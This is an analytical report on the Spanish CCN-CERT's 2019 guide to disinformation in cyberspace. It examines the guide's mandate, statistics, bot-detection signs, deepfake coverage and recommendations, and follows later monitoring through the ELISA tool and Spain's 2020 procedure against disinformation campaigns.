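# CCN-CERT on disinformation and AI-generated influence operations

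## What the CCN-CERT is and how it came to write about disinformation

The CCN-CERT is the team that responds to cyber incidents in Spain's public sector. It is part of the National Cryptologic Centre (Centro Criptológico Nacional, CCN), which belongs to the country's intelligence service, the National Intelligence Centre (CNI). CERT stands for computer emergency response team, a unit that detects intrusions into computer networks and helps the victims recover. In February 2019 the CCN-CERT published a guide for the general public on how states and other groups use false or misleading information online to sway public opinion. The guide is called BP/13 for short because it is number 13 in a series of good-practice reports. It came out before AI-written text and AI-made video became cheap and common, and later Spanish assessments cover both.

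Several Spanish bodies write about these subjects and are easy to confuse. The Department of National Security (DSN), in the Prime Minister's office, writes the government's annual national security report and works with a forum of outside experts that publishes on disinformation. The DSN is separate from the CCN-CERT, so DSN documents are not evidence of the CCN-CERT's views.

### A computer security team inside an intelligence service

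Law 11/2002, which governs the CNI, requires the service to give the government the intelligence it needs to prevent threats to Spain's independence, its national interests and the stability of its institutions (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2002). Royal Decree 421/2004 makes the CNI's director the head of the CCN as well, with responsibility for coordinating the public bodies that use ciphers and for the security of information technology (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2004).

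At first this covered little beyond classified systems and cipher equipment, as Javier Candau, head of the CCN's cybersecurity department, told the Spanish parliament's joint committee on national security in September 2018. The transcript (Cortes Generales, 2018) is the best public account of how the team works. Candau explained that a 2010 decree on the National Security Framework, a compulsory set of security measures for public bodies, extended the CCN's services to the whole public administration. That meant some 13,000 national, regional and local bodies and another 18,000 public-sector entities.

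The CCN-CERT dates from 15 December 2006, according to *CCN-CERT (ES)*, its entry in TF-CSIRT's directory of European response teams. The entry lists public administrations and companies of strategic interest to Spain among those it serves. Other bodies serve everyone else. The National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE) helps citizens and private firms, a centre for critical infrastructure covers essential services such as power and water, and the armed forces have their own command.

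Most of the team's work is technical. Its early warning system places a probe where an organisation's network meets the internet and checks the traffic against a list of known malicious software, which staff update daily. When the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide on 12 May 2017, the team received a sample from the telecoms company Telefónica, found that more than 60 per cent of antivirus programs missed it, and had a first "vaccine" ready that afternoon. The team handled about 26,500 incidents in 2017, 26.5 per cent more than in 2016, according to the final report of parliament's inquiry into cybersecurity, the Cortes Generales' *Ponencia para el estudio de diversas cuestiones relativas a la ciberseguridad* (2019). Candau told the committee not to be alarmed by such increases, because detection had also improved.

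Few incidents are serious, but sources differ on how many. The CNI's director told lawmakers that there were 38,000 incidents in 2018, of which 102 were serious, or one every three or four days (Gerrard, 2019). BP/13, *Desinformación en el ciberespacio* (Centro Criptológico Nacional, 2019), opens with a figure of three attacks of "critical or very high" danger every day, about ten times as many. The two figures may be based on different thresholds, but the guide has no explanation of its figure.

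By 2018 the team had issued some 300 guides, which Candau said drew about 225,000 downloads a year. The two series relevant here are labelled BP and IA. BP reports (*buenas prácticas*, good practices) give practical advice to a general audience. IA reports cover threats, and the label does not stand for artificial intelligence, although "IA" is also the Spanish abbreviation for it. The best known is the yearly survey of cyberthreats and trends, which in 2018 came as a short public version and a fuller one of about 200 pages.

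Neither BP nor IA reports have the force of law, unlike the National Security Framework, which requires public bodies to apply up to 75 security measures (though Candau pointed out that it carries no penalties). On the second page of BP/13, the CCN disclaims any implied warranty and any liability for harm resulting from use of the information. A BP report is best read as advice and an IA report as an assessment.

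### The vocabulary

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread deliberately to deceive, cause harm or make money. One example is an invented notice that polling stations are closing early, posted to keep one party's voters at home. Some officials use the word more narrowly. Olmo y Romero (2019), writing in *Desinformación* as Spain's ambassador for hybrid threats and cybersecurity, used it only for inaccurate information spread to destabilise. That definition would exclude news made up to sell advertising.

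An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does, and the material it spreads can be true. In 2016, for example, hackers stole documents from the US Democratic Party and leaked them during the presidential campaign. Candau told the committee that the attackers had used five internet addresses belonging to Spanish town halls and small firms to get the material out.

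The European Union later adopted the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which emphasises manipulative behaviour more than whether the content is false. A foreign agency that secretly runs a website made to look like a local newspaper is engaged in FIMI even when every article is accurate.

Synthetic media means text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, such as a portrait of a non-existent person for a fake profile. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, such as a candidate announcing their withdrawal the day before a vote. A bot is a social media account run by software. Bots can often be recognized by how much they post. Javier Lesaca, a historian and visiting researcher at Columbia University, told the parliamentary inquiry about accounts posting 752 messages a day about the French yellow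 vest protests, roughly one every two minutes around the clock.

### From the 2017 strategy to February 2019

Spain added influence campaigns to its security doctrine in December 2017, when it approved a new National Security Strategy. ESMARTCITY (2018) reported that the two largest parties and the centrist Ciudadanos agreed to it. The Strategy presents hybrid action as one of the country's main security challenges. In a hybrid action, a state or non-state adversary combines several instruments. The list of instruments that the CCN-CERT later quoted in BP/13 includes military means, cyberattacks, economic pressure and influence campaigns on social networks. The list separates influence campaigns from cyberattacks, which matters for the dispute over the CCN-CERT's role.

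By then, the debate about disinformation included a domestic case, the Catalan crisis. On 1 October 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum in defiance of Spain's Constitutional Court, and in November the committee heard a researcher from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, whose slides covered Russian interference in the vote. Candau's 2018 slides listed what he called "operation Catalonia" under disinformation and the promotion of a narrative. Castellana Gamisans, a member for the pro-independence party ERC, objected that no state institution had given him reliable data showing any such campaign in favour of a Catalan republic. Candau answered that the CCN used the phrase to mean attacks on public administrations, and that 75 state bodies had been attacked between the referendum and the regional election of 21 December.

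That answer did not settle the point about disinformation. Lesaca came closer by pointing to several accounts that had been very active in the Catalan crisis and kept sharing the same plainly false content. He inferred that one real person was running them on behalf of some organisation. Identical behaviour is decent evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show which organisation was involved or whether any voter changed their mind. Olmo y Romero also wrote of "possible" Russian interference when she listed Catalonia alongside the Brexit referendum and the American, French and German elections.

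The EU was also under growing pressure to respond to disinformation. Olmo y Romero traces a change in its policy from 2017, when member states began to treat cybersecurity and the manipulation of information as connected issues. The European Commission convened a group of experts on fake news. The Cambridge Analytica scandal then exposed the misuse of Facebook users' personal data in election campaigns, and in an EU-wide poll 83 per cent of respondents called disinformation a danger to democracy. The EU approved its Action Plan against Disinformation in December 2018, ahead of European elections in May 2019 and more than twenty votes across the continent that year.

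On 14 February 2019 the CNI's director, Félix Sanz Roldán, appeared before the parliamentary inquiry. Galán Cordero (2019), in an analysis for the Elcano institute, places the publication of BP/13 just after this appearance. The official summary of the appearance gives little reason to think it led to the publication. Sanz Roldán talked about WannaCry, network probes, the difficulty of proving who is behind an attack and the need for more legislation. Fake news comes up once, in a remark that artificial intelligence could be an important tool for dealing with it.

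Lesaca testified by video link the same day, on a subject much closer to the guide's. He described four steps in a disinformation campaign: finding an adversary's social weak points, building narratives that aggravate them, setting up its own media outlets, and using automated accounts to spread the message to a larger audience. He started from the premise that liberal democracy depends on free and well-informed public opinion, and the CCN-CERT starts BP/13 with much the same premise.

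The day after the hearing, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 28 April. Local, regional and European elections were already due in May. A guide of more than thirty pages was presumably well advanced by then, so the May elections are more likely to have prompted it than the April one. Officials were fairly relaxed about the vote count, because Spaniards vote on paper. Arteaga (2019), in *Desinformación, elecciones y ponencia*, found more concern about campaigns to influence how people voted, and cited BP/13 on this point.

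### A question of mandate

BP/13 is a guide to disinformation for ordinary people. Five months before it came out, Candau, the CCN's head of cybersecurity, told parliament that the CCN-CERT "does not talk about disinformation" because it kept to cyberattacks. He said fake news worried him a great deal, but judging whether a story was false was "too swampy" a terrain for a technician. When a member asked how to protect ordinary people, he replied that this was INCIBE's mission and that his team had enough work already.

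The legal texts mostly support Candau's 2018 position. The 2004 decree lets the CCN write and circulate guides, but their stated purpose, according to the government's Administración Electrónica portal, is the security of information technology in the administration. In the opening pages of BP/13, the CCN-CERT describes its own competence as managing cyber incidents that affect public bodies and public companies. Joaquín Castellón, the DSN's operational director, told the inquiry in September 2017 that cybersecurity covers malicious disruption of technology. He considered influence campaigns illicit but outside cybersecurity, because they leave the technology unaltered. BP/13 treats such campaigns as a cybersecurity matter largely through its choice of words, calling an attempt to erode public opinion a "cyberattack" even though anonymous accounts posting slogans have not broken into anything.

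The matter is more delicate because the CCN-CERT belongs to an intelligence service, the CNI. Telecinco credited the guide to the CNI itself in its headline, *El CNI crea una guía para combatir 'fake news'*. An intelligence service that advises citizens on which sources to distrust invites suspicion, however sensible the advice. The CCN-CERT concedes in BP/13 that hostile campaigns use the same channels and methods as legitimate political persuasion, and that telling the two apart is hard. A mistake would mean treating one side of a domestic argument, most obviously the one over Catalonia, as a foreign threat.

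There is also a reasonable case for a CERT writing about disinformation. Intrusion and influence are often part of the same operation. The 2016 leak began as a hack, and a team that only repaired the servers would have missed the purpose of the attack. Bot networks, concealed internet addresses and cloned news sites are technical objects, and a CERT is better placed than most public bodies to explain them. The boundary had already begun to blur by September 2018. In the same session in which Candau disowned the subject, he reported that the group of threats containing cyberwar, hybrid war and disinformation had risen from fifth to third place in the CCN's ranking. BP/13 also only gives advice, and a body needs far less legal authority to explain how a manipulation works than to order the removal of a post.

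Two other arguments for the guide are weaker than they look. The CNI's founding law refers to threats to the stability of institutions, but it tasks the CNI with informing the government, which is different from educating the public. The National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the National Security Council approved on 12 April 2019, came two months too late to authorise the guide. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad 2019* (2019) extends cybersecurity into politics and society and treats cyberspace as a channel for influencing public opinion, including in elections. This is very close to the thinking behind BP/13, but the strategy keeps the old distinction between threats to technology and malicious uses of it. Candau had in any case told parliament that a strategy is a political document, while officials act under laws and decrees.

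The CCN-CERT was probably acting within its powers when it published advice, but at their limit in choosing this subject and audience. The guide draws on the CCN-CERT's experience with fake accounts and automated posting. The CCN-CERT has no special expertise in how disinformation affects public trust, so its claims about that are only as reliable as the surveys and studies it cites.

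## The February 2019 report on disinformation in cyberspace

The CCN-CERT finished the 33-page guide BP/13 shortly before the parliamentary hearing of 14 February 2019; the file's digital signature dates from 11 February. The Centro Criptológico Nacional begins the guide by arguing that an attacker can damage a country's public opinion in much the same way as a hacker damages a computer system. Companies and public bodies have plans for repairing a broken network, and the losses are mostly money and equipment. But a liberal democracy depends on citizens debating rationally, an idea the guide takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, so damage to that debate could harm the system of government.

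The comparison is limited because a network has a normal state that engineers can restore, whereas a public debate is supposed to contain quarrels, bad arguments and foreign opinions. Two months after the guide came out, Galán Cordero (2019) raised a related objection in *El papel del sector privado en la lucha contra la desinformación*. He wrote that it is better not to equate disinformation with an attack on computer systems because, although the two may have the same purpose, disinformation works by a different route and needs different tools.

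### Six reasons to use disinformation

The CCN-CERT gives six reasons why hostile governments and groups increasingly use disinformation. It is cheap, since anyone can build a website in a few days that looks as professional as a century-old newspaper's. It is hard to trace, because anonymous profiles and software that masks internet addresses hide the author. Much of it is also legal, since in a democracy it is not a crime to run dozens of anonymous accounts or to found an outlet that publishes unchecked stories. Its effects are hard to prove. It exploits disputes that a country already has, which makes it difficult to accuse an outsider of causing them. Finally, it uses the same channels and some of the same automation as legitimate political campaigning.

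The CCN-CERT describes low production costs and easy distribution under the heading "high level of effectiveness", but on the next page of BP/13 it concedes that it is still very hard to show that attempts to alter public opinion change how citizens behave. A campaign could reach millions of people for little money without changing any votes, and governments might still think it worth trying.

### The 90 per cent figure

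The guide's headline statistic is that nearly 90 per cent of Spaniards aged 16 to 65 could fall victim to a disinformation attack. According to BP/13, 92 per cent of this age group get news from the internet every day and 85 per cent get it through social networks. At best, these figures measure how many people a false story could reach, not how many would believe it.

The figure is also doubtful as a measure of exposure, because the CCN-CERT appears to have misread its data. It credits the two percentages to ONTSI, Spain's national telecommunications observatory, but the chart below them is from the digital advertising association IAB. IAB Spain's *Estudio Anual de Redes Sociales 2018* (2018) reports the same percentages for general internet and social network use. Of 30 million people aged 16 to 65, 27.6 million (92 per cent) used the internet at least weekly and 25.5 million (85 per cent)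 used social networks. Neither number is about news, and people mainly used the networks to chat and to see what their contacts were doing.

Surveys that did ask about news give lower figures. In 2017, 66 per cent of people in Spain read news sites, newspapers or magazines online, according to Statista's *Share of individuals reading online news sites, newspapers or news magazines*. That figure may cover a different age range, but it is probably closer to the truth than 92 per cent. The share is higher among internet users, with 84.6 per cent of respondents reading current news online in a survey the CCN-CERT quotes from AIMC, an association that measures media audiences. But internet users are easier to reach than the whole population, and only about two thirds of them called the internet their main source of information (AIMC, 2019).

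Other surveys come closer to measuring vulnerability. BP/13 cites research by the universities of Oxford and Navarra in which barely three in ten Spanish internet users knew that an algorithm selects the news they see on Facebook. Galán Cordero cites a 2018 EU poll in which 55 per cent of Spaniards felt confident of recognising false news, the lowest share in the EU, compared with 87 per cent of Danes. These figures measure only confidence, so the Danes may not have been any better at recognising false news.

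General Ballesteros of the DSN later said that disinformation had been "minimal" in Spain's three rounds of elections in 2019, according to The Diplomat in Spain. The DSN relied on cases sent by other government bodies, so it would have missed any that went unreported. But his statement and the 90 per cent figure can both be true, because the figure is a poor measure of actual harm.

### Damage to trust, and a warning against exaggeration

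The CCN-CERT expects disinformation to reduce trust in the press and in public institutions, weaken the belief that citizens can inform themselves well enough to govern, and increase polarisation. According to BP/13, 44 per cent of Spaniards trusted the media in 2018 and 24 per cent trusted the institutions of government. These figures show that trust was low, but not that disinformation was the cause. The CCN-CERT attributes the decline in trust in the media to long-term changes in society, politics, technology and journalism, which hostile campaigns exploit.

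The evidence on polarisation, as the guide presents it, also does not show how divided people would have been without outside interference. One study the guide cites found that supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton barely talked to each other online during the 2016 campaign. Another found two separate camps in the Italian debate on immigration, and some signs that foreign media had helped widen the division.

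The guide's best argument concerns citizens' belief in their own judgement. If newspapers and academics around the world credit a hostile state with swinging elections, the state gains a reputation for power that it may not deserve, and citizens may conclude that there is no point in trying to inform themselves. Exaggerating a campaign can therefore help it achieve its aims. The CCN-CERT asks researchers and journalists to report a campaign's actual size and to compare it with the legitimate information that people receive, which is usually greater in quantity and quality. It also wants the public to know that some states pretend to be capable of "total manipulation" when they lack the resources and, in many cases, the ambition.

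The CCN-CERT doesn't follow this advice consistently. In its introduction, it quotes the Russian general Valery Gerasimov on how a prosperous state can descend into armed conflict within months or even days. Two pages later, it says in a bold heading that more than 20 million Spaniards are at risk. The warning about exaggeration comes on page 15, when many readers will already have formed the impression it is meant to prevent.

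### How a campaign works

According to BP/13, every campaign follows the same four steps, whether a state or a smaller group is behind it. The organisers first look for social and political divisions in a country. They then write stories that play on those divisions, in versions suited to different audiences and platforms. Next they set up their own media outlets to publish the stories. Finally, they use automated accounts to push the material to chosen audiences without waiting for anyone to visit the outlet.

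The researcher Javier Lesaca described almost the same sequence to parliament three days after the date on the guide. The CCN-CERT illustrates the first step with the Islamic State group, which studied the grievances of Sunni communities in Iraq and Syria before offering them a new social contract, and with Russia's "alleged" interference in the United States. The pattern is plausible, but two main examples are too few to show that all campaigns follow it, and a forged screenshot can spread on WhatsApp without a media outlet or a bot.

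The guide then describes ten elements of a campaign. Two of them, fake news and misleading framing, are about content. Its most detailed example of fake news is Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign that claimed the US government had created the AIDS virus. The story appeared in an obscure Indian newspaper in July 1983 and attracted little notice. Outlets in other countries gradually picked it up, and nearly four years later, on 30 March 1987, the American network CBS mentioned it on a prime-time programme.

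The example of framing is less convincing. On the day of the Catalan referendum, the Russian state broadcaster RT ran a Spanish headline about "brutal repression" by the police, with a photograph of a man lying on the ground with his eyes closed and his forehead bleeding. The CCN-CERT accepts that the photograph was real and that the text contained no explicit lie, but objects that a reader who saw only the headline and picture might think people had died. That is possible, but many ordinary newspapers also choose dramatic pictures. RT's links to the Russian state are a reason to be wary of its motives, but they don't make an accurate report of police violence false. The guide contains no test for telling legitimate persuasion from interference, and this case shows why one is needed.

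The other eight elements concern distribution:

- new outlets that hide their owners, editors or address
- anonymous discussion forums
- fake or stolen profiles of real people and institutions
- bots
- hybrid accounts, the guide's term for false identities that an organised group runs covertly and makes look like real people
- "guest stars", influential people who take a side in a dispute without any visible stake in it
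- the algorithms of social networks
- paid advertisements.

The CCN-CERT calls algorithms "involuntary allies" of the attackers, who don't control them. The algorithms show people content they are likely to agree with, and advertisers can then target each camp separately. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, paid Facebook to promote more than 3,000 messages to Americans, some supporting Muslims and others stirring up hostility to them.

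Only one of the guide's cases has an effect that is easy to measure. On 23 April 2013, a group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, which the guide mistakenly calls a shooting. US share prices fell by more than 150 points within minutes. The market reacted so quickly to a single message that cause and effect are clear, which is rarely true of elections. The case also involved a hack, so it is closer to the CCN-CERT's usual work than most of what the guide covers.

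### Two paragraphs on deepfakes

BP/13 covers deepfakes in two short paragraphs under the heading "deep fake news". The CCN-CERT describes software that alters the sound and mouth movements in real footage of officials and politicians. It warns that such videos could spread convincing but partly or wholly falsified speeches. The report gives no example of a deepfake, no signs for recognising one, and no recommendation specifically about them.

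The description covers only one kind of deepfake. It omits voice imitation without video and fully synthetic footage. A footnote to the recommendations mentions tools for checking when someone uploaded a video and whether earlier versions exist. These tools could expose an altered speech if the original is online, but would be of little use if there was no original.

### Testing the bot signs on one account

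The most practical part of the guide is a list of seven signs that software is running an account. Readers can test these signs on the Catalan case in the next chapter. BP/13 describes @ivan226622 as one of the accounts most active in spreading criticism of the Spanish government around the 2017 referendum. "Iván" appeared to be an Asian man with a passion for technology, business and news. The account had 1,287 followers and had posted 580,000 messages since November 2012.

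The guide treats more than fifty messages a day as unusually high. Over the roughly 1,800 days from November 2012 to October 2017, the account averaged about 320 messages a day, more than six times that threshold.

The case seems to come from an article that BP/13 cites elsewhere. Lesaca (2017), in *Why did Russian social media swarm the digital conversation about Catalan independence?*, examined the 100 accounts that most actively shared posts about Catalonia from RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. He judged that nine behaved like humans, seven were official accounts of the two outlets and the other 84, including @ivan226622, were most likely bots. His article and the guide together allow a partial check against the seven signs.

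| Sign of a bot in BP/13 | Did @ivan226622 show it? |
|---|---|
| No identifiable real person | Yes, according to the CCN-CERT, though the profile had photographs and personal interests |
| Unusually high activity | Yes, about 320 messages a day |
| Few followers, or followers that look like bots | Unclear: it had 1,287, but the guide does not describe them |
| No conversation with other users | Unknown |
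| No original content | Yes, according to Lesaca |
| Few subjects | Doubtful: it had been posting for almost five years before the referendum |
| Few sources | Probably: most of the 84 accounts relied mainly on RT and Sputnik |

The account clearly shows three of the seven signs and probably a fourth. The strongest evidence that it belonged to a network is that it published the same items at the same time as other accounts, including @bobbit2266, as both Lesaca and the CCN-CERT observed. This isn't on the list of signs, and an ordinary user looking at one profile would be unlikely to notice it, because it requires comparing several accounts.

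The CCN-CERT lists @ivan226622 under hybrid accounts, although Lesaca thought it was probably a bot. The two labels can overlap, since an organised group can invent a person and use software to post. But the guide describes hybrid accounts as hiding the usual signs of automation, and posting 320 messages a day is a conspicuous sign. The account would have been a better example in the chapter on bots. The fifty-message threshold also needs care, because a busy news organisation can easily exceed it without deceiving anyone.

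The case also doesn't show how much influence Russia had in Catalonia. Lesaca's 84 per cent applies to the accounts that most actively shared content from Russian outlets, not to the whole debate, and one would expect to find automation among such accounts. The CCN-CERT infers that a single person or organisation ran @ivan226622 and the matching accounts, but doesn't say who.

M. C. McGrath, an American specialist in social networks, disputed the broader claims about Catalonia, telling a UK parliamentary committee in 2018 that analysts had ignored bots spreading messages against independence. According to the Catalan news site ElNacional.cat, one of his examples was a post critical of the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont that had almost 16,000 retweets but only 99 likes, a pattern he considered typical of bots. McGrath was criticising the newspaper El País and the Elcano institute, not the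 CCN-CERT, but his point also applies to BP/13, whose Spanish examples all involve material hostile to the Spanish state.

Later data also suggest a small Russian role, at least in one campaign. DFRLab's *Catalonia Twitter Takedown* analysed a set of pro-independence accounts released by Twitter. Accounts set to Spanish and Catalan had the most reach, and those set to Russian had almost none. But users choose their language setting, so it is weak evidence of where they were.

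### The ten recommendations

BP/13 ends with ten pieces of advice for citizens. They should find out who publishes a story, doubt screenshots, ask who shared an item and when, and watch for fake accounts that seem human. They should seek sources beyond those an algorithm offers, read past the headline, and distrust guest stars and political advertising from unidentified sponsors. The last two recommendations are to argue calmly and not to pass on unverified material.

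Some of this advice can be used immediately, such as running a reverse image search, which can reveal that a photograph of a supposed riot is years old. Other advice is less reliable. The CCN-CERT suggests searching for a headline, on the grounds that other media will have picked up a true story. A genuine exclusive would fail this test on its first day, and the AIDS story from Operation Infektion would eventually have passed it. The advice on guest stars doesn't explain how to tell a paid campaigner from a celebrity with sincere opinions. The guide also cites no evidence that following such advice makes people better at spotting false stories.

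The CCN-CERT extends responsibility beyond individuals. It asks academics to keep studying the effects of disinformation, and says that public institutions must develop the means to detect and neutralise campaigns. It adds that private companies have an obligation to stop hostile groups from using their platforms, but cites no law that creates one. Galán Cordero noted that Germany and France had already passed laws on the subject, and wanted Spain's next cybersecurity strategy to place duties on large companies such as Facebook and Twitter.

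### Reception in 2019 and later editions

The early coverage was mostly favourable and stayed close to the text. Telecinco led with the recommendations and mentioned how hard it is to prove that disinformation changes behaviour. Its list of the challenges of countering campaigns left out the need to judge a hostile actor's real capabilities, and with it the warning about exaggeration. The Real Instituto Elcano (2019) reviewed the guide in the March issue of its cybersecurity bulletin. Galán Cordero made the clearest criticism that spring when he objected to equating disinformation with cyberattacks, but he too repeated the 90 per cent figure without questioning it.

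The figure also appeared on a Universidad de Burgos website, which reproduced all ten recommendations. On 30 April, two days after the general election, the chair of the university's information security committee recommended the guide in an email to staff and students. In that email, *Actuaciones frente a las campañas de desinformación en el ciberespacio*, Iglesias Río (2019) called on the whole university community to help "actively neutralise" disinformation. BP/13 assigns that task to public institutions and recommends only that citizens be careful about what they believe and share.

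The CCN-CERT does not appear to have published a revised edition of BP/13, though it has updated other guides in the series, such as BP/01, the Centro Criptológico Nacional's *Principios y recomendaciones básicas en Ciberseguridad* (2021). The DSN's expert forum still cited the 2019 text of BP/13 when it discussed guest stars in its work for 2024, which the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional (2025) published.

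## Monitoring and the state procedure, 2019 to 2022

In BP/13, the CCN-CERT said that public institutions needed ways of detecting disinformation campaigns. Its parent body, the CCN, had a tool for this, ELISA, by November 2019, about fourteen months after Candau told parliament that the CCN-CERT did not deal with the subject. ELISA monitors public websites and social networks. In November 2020 the government published a procedure for handling suspected campaigns, including who investigates them and who responds.

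### ELISA, the "digital observatory"

*Spain Use New Cyber-Monitor Against Online Disinformation* (Sweeney, 2020) reports that the CCN describes ELISA as a "digital observatory" that helps it monitor open sources and profile media and social networks. Open sources are pages anyone can read, so the tool does not cover private messages. Its stated target is systematic and malicious campaigns that try to polarise or destabilise society for the benefit of a foreign state.

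The most detailed account is Notife's *El Servicio Secreto español vigila las campañas de desinformación en la red* (2020), which relies partly on unnamed officials. WSWS's *Spain’s ruling PSOE, Podemos use “anti-disinformation” tool for internet spying* (2020) credits many of the same details to the Madrid daily El País. The two articles probably draw on the same reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

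The CCN's watchlist grew from a few dozen sites to about 350 by November 2020, according to Notife. The CCN classed a site as "potentially disinforming" using indicators of transparency and traceability, such as whether the site hid its origin, sources, owners or funding. With this method, the CCN does not have to rule on every story. But an honest blogger may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a state broadcaster that openly names its owner would do well on the same indicators.

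Notife also gives the share of each kind of site. The numbers below apply those shares to a total of 350.

| Kind of site | Share | Approximate number | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-system, in Spanish | 35% | 123 | Half were anonymous |
| Pro-Russian | 25% | 88 | A third were in Russia and a third in Spain |
| Far right | 22% | 77 | Servers in Spain, elsewhere in Europe, Latin America and the US |
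| Far left | 18% | 63 | Same range of locations |

Only about 30 of the 350 sites were pro-Russian and based in Russia. Three quarters were in categories that describe a site's politics and show no link to a foreign state, which seems inconsistent with ELISA's stated target.

One reason to monitor both political extremes is that pro-Russian messages vary with the audience, as Rodríguez Díaz describes in an article on the DSN's website. For the far right, Russia represents authority and traditional values, while for the far left it represents nostalgia for socialism and resistance to the United States. Notife reports that false stories about the origin of the coronavirus appeared in several languages on sites with seemingly opposed politics, then moved from fringe sites to larger ones. Monitoring only openly pro-Russian sites would miss much of this. But a site that repeats a story useful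 to Russia isn't necessarily working for Russia.

The CCN published one ELISA report, on what it called "anti-globalist" narratives. WSWS reports that the CCN counted 1,808 items on 157 online platforms between April and September 2020. That averages about two items per platform per month, and the count does not measure how many people read them. The narratives centred on the claim that democracies serve hidden elites. Some of the sites also blamed a "Jewish lobby", in which they included the financier George Soros.

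A CCN presentation on the features of disinformation narratives and media is more troubling. According to WSWS, its list of possible signs included portraying the state as violent or corrupt, and supporting organisations that reveal state secrets, such as WikiLeaks. WSWS is a Trotskyist site that considers ELISA a weapon against the working class, which its evidence does not support. But if it reported the list accurately, the CCN was also looking at opinions. A journalist investigating police corruption would show the first sign, and the CCN-CERT had warned in BP/13 that hostile campaigns are hard to tell from legitimate persuasion.

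The news site OK Diario published the report on anti-globalist narratives on 14 October 2020. The far-right party Vox took the report to be about itself, although it did not mention the party. A week later, in a no-confidence debate, Vox's leader Santiago Abascal asked Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez how much he owed to Soros. Notife reports that the list of 350 sites contained no party website and no news outlet "properly speaking". Even without listing a party's website, an intelligence service can class an argument the party uses as possible disinformation.

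The CCN sent ELISA's findings to a government commission every two weeks and had no power to close or censor a site. The detailed accounts of ELISA all date from late 2020, so it is unclear whether it still runs. They also differ on when it started. According to Notife, the CCN had the tool by November 2019, but according to WSWS, the CCN designed it at the end of 2019 and began using it around April 2020.

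### The 2020 Procedure

The government approved its first protocol against disinformation in March 2019 but did not publish it, according to *España* (2021), an analysis by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19. The National Security Council, which helps the prime minister direct security policy, approved an updated version on 6 October 2020. The official gazette (BOE) published it on 5 November as *Orden PCM/1030/2020* (2020).

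The Procedure's main purpose is to organise Spain's part in the EU's 2018 action plan. It assigns tasks to public bodies, sets up channels for sharing information and provides for work on a national strategy. It has four levels of activation.

| Level | What happens | Who acts | How it ends or moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring, early warning, and investigation of a campaign's origin and purpose | Six government bodies, including the CNI and the DSN | They close the case or pass it up |
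| 2 | Assessment of the impact and proposals for a response | The Permanent Commission against Disinformation | A public communication campaign, or a move to level 3 |
| 3 | Strategic decisions and public communication | The Situation Committee, which handles national crises | No stated test for moving up, apart from the trigger for level 4 |
| 4 | Political management of the response | The National Security Council | Applies when Spain publicly attributes a campaign to another state |

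Only level 4 has a specific trigger. For the other levels, the government set no minimum number of posts, audience size or degree of harm, so officials decide case by case whether a campaign is serious enough to move to a higher level.

The Permanent Commission consists of the same six bodies that work at level 1: the CNI, the DSN, the State Secretariat for Communication, and offices from the interior, foreign and economic ministries. The DSN's director normally chairs the commission and acts as its secretary, while the State Secretariat for Communication coordinates it. The secretariat therefore has a leading role in deciding how to respond to disinformation, while also coordinating the government's own information policy. It is also Spain's single contact point with the EU on disinformation.

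The Procedure lists the CNI as a member of the commission, a level 1 body and one of the "competent public authorities". The CNI has no special right to decide that something is disinformation. The Procedure doesn't mention the CCN, the CCN-CERT or ELISA. The CCN's role comes from its place inside the CNI and from the reports it sends to the commission.

### A campaign from detection to response

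Suppose a forged letter from the postal service appears online two weeks before a general election. It claims that postal votes from three provinces will not count because of a strike. Twenty anonymous websites publish it within an hour, and hundreds of bots share it.

At level 1, ELISA might pick up the identical posts, and the CNI would alert the other five bodies. Together they would try to find out who forged the letter and who was spreading it. They could also use the EU's Rapid Alert System, a platform active since March 2019 on which member states share information about disinformation campaigns (Cotino Hueso, 2022). If the forger turned out to be a student with a few dozen readers, the officials could close the case.

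If the letter kept spreading, the Permanent Commission would meet at level 2 to assess the likely effect on the vote. The DSN's director could set up a special coordination cell. The obvious response would be a public statement that postal votes will count as usual. If that didn't end the matter, the State Secretariat for Communication would inform the political leadership. The Situation Committee would then take over at level 3 and could order a larger communication campaign.

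The case would reach level 4 only if Spain publicly blamed another country. The National Security Council would then coordinate the political response. The government did not specify what that response might include.

The Procedure does not let officials remove the letter or block the twenty sites without another law or the platforms' cooperation. The electoral authorities have no seat on the commission, even though the EU's plan expects national contact points to work closely with them when disinformation affects an election. ARTICLE 19 criticised this omission. The commission may invite outside experts but does not have to.

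The first three levels would work much the same way if the forger were Spanish and had no foreign backer, so the Procedure is broader than ELISA's stated target.

### Who can blame another state

Under the Procedure, the National Security Council coordinates the response "in case of" public attribution, but there is no rule on who makes the attribution. Presumably the prime minister and the Council decide, since the case is by then at the level of political management. The Procedure also has no standard of evidence.

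In May 2021, General Ballesteros, the DSN's director, gave parliament's national security committee some idea of the standard for attribution. According to the Cortes Generales transcript, he distinguished legal attribution, which requires irrefutable proof, from "political" attribution, where everything points to the same author but the proof is incomplete. He added that a country that makes an accusation alone finds reprisals harder to bear than a group of countries does.

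Governments often have to act on incomplete evidence, so a political attribution can be reasonable. But an accusation that rests on secret intelligence and falls short of proof is very hard for outsiders to check, especially when it helps one side during an election campaign.

### Objections and the government's replies

Press associations asked who would decide what counted as disinformation, Notife reports. Only government representatives sat on the commission, and officials would decide when civil society experts could attend. One of the Procedure's aims added to the concern: promoting "truthful, complete and timely" information from reliable sources, which seems to assume that the state knows what is true. ARTICLE 19 pointed out that international law does not prohibit false statements as such. A state may restrict speech only under a clear law, to protect a recognised interest such as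 public health or national security, and by means that are necessary and proportionate.

DSN officials replied that they were looking for organised campaigns, which more often distort real facts than invent them. Ballesteros told parliament that security policy must not damage the constitutional right to free expression "even in passing", and that false stories can be a symptom of a campaign but are not the key to detecting one.

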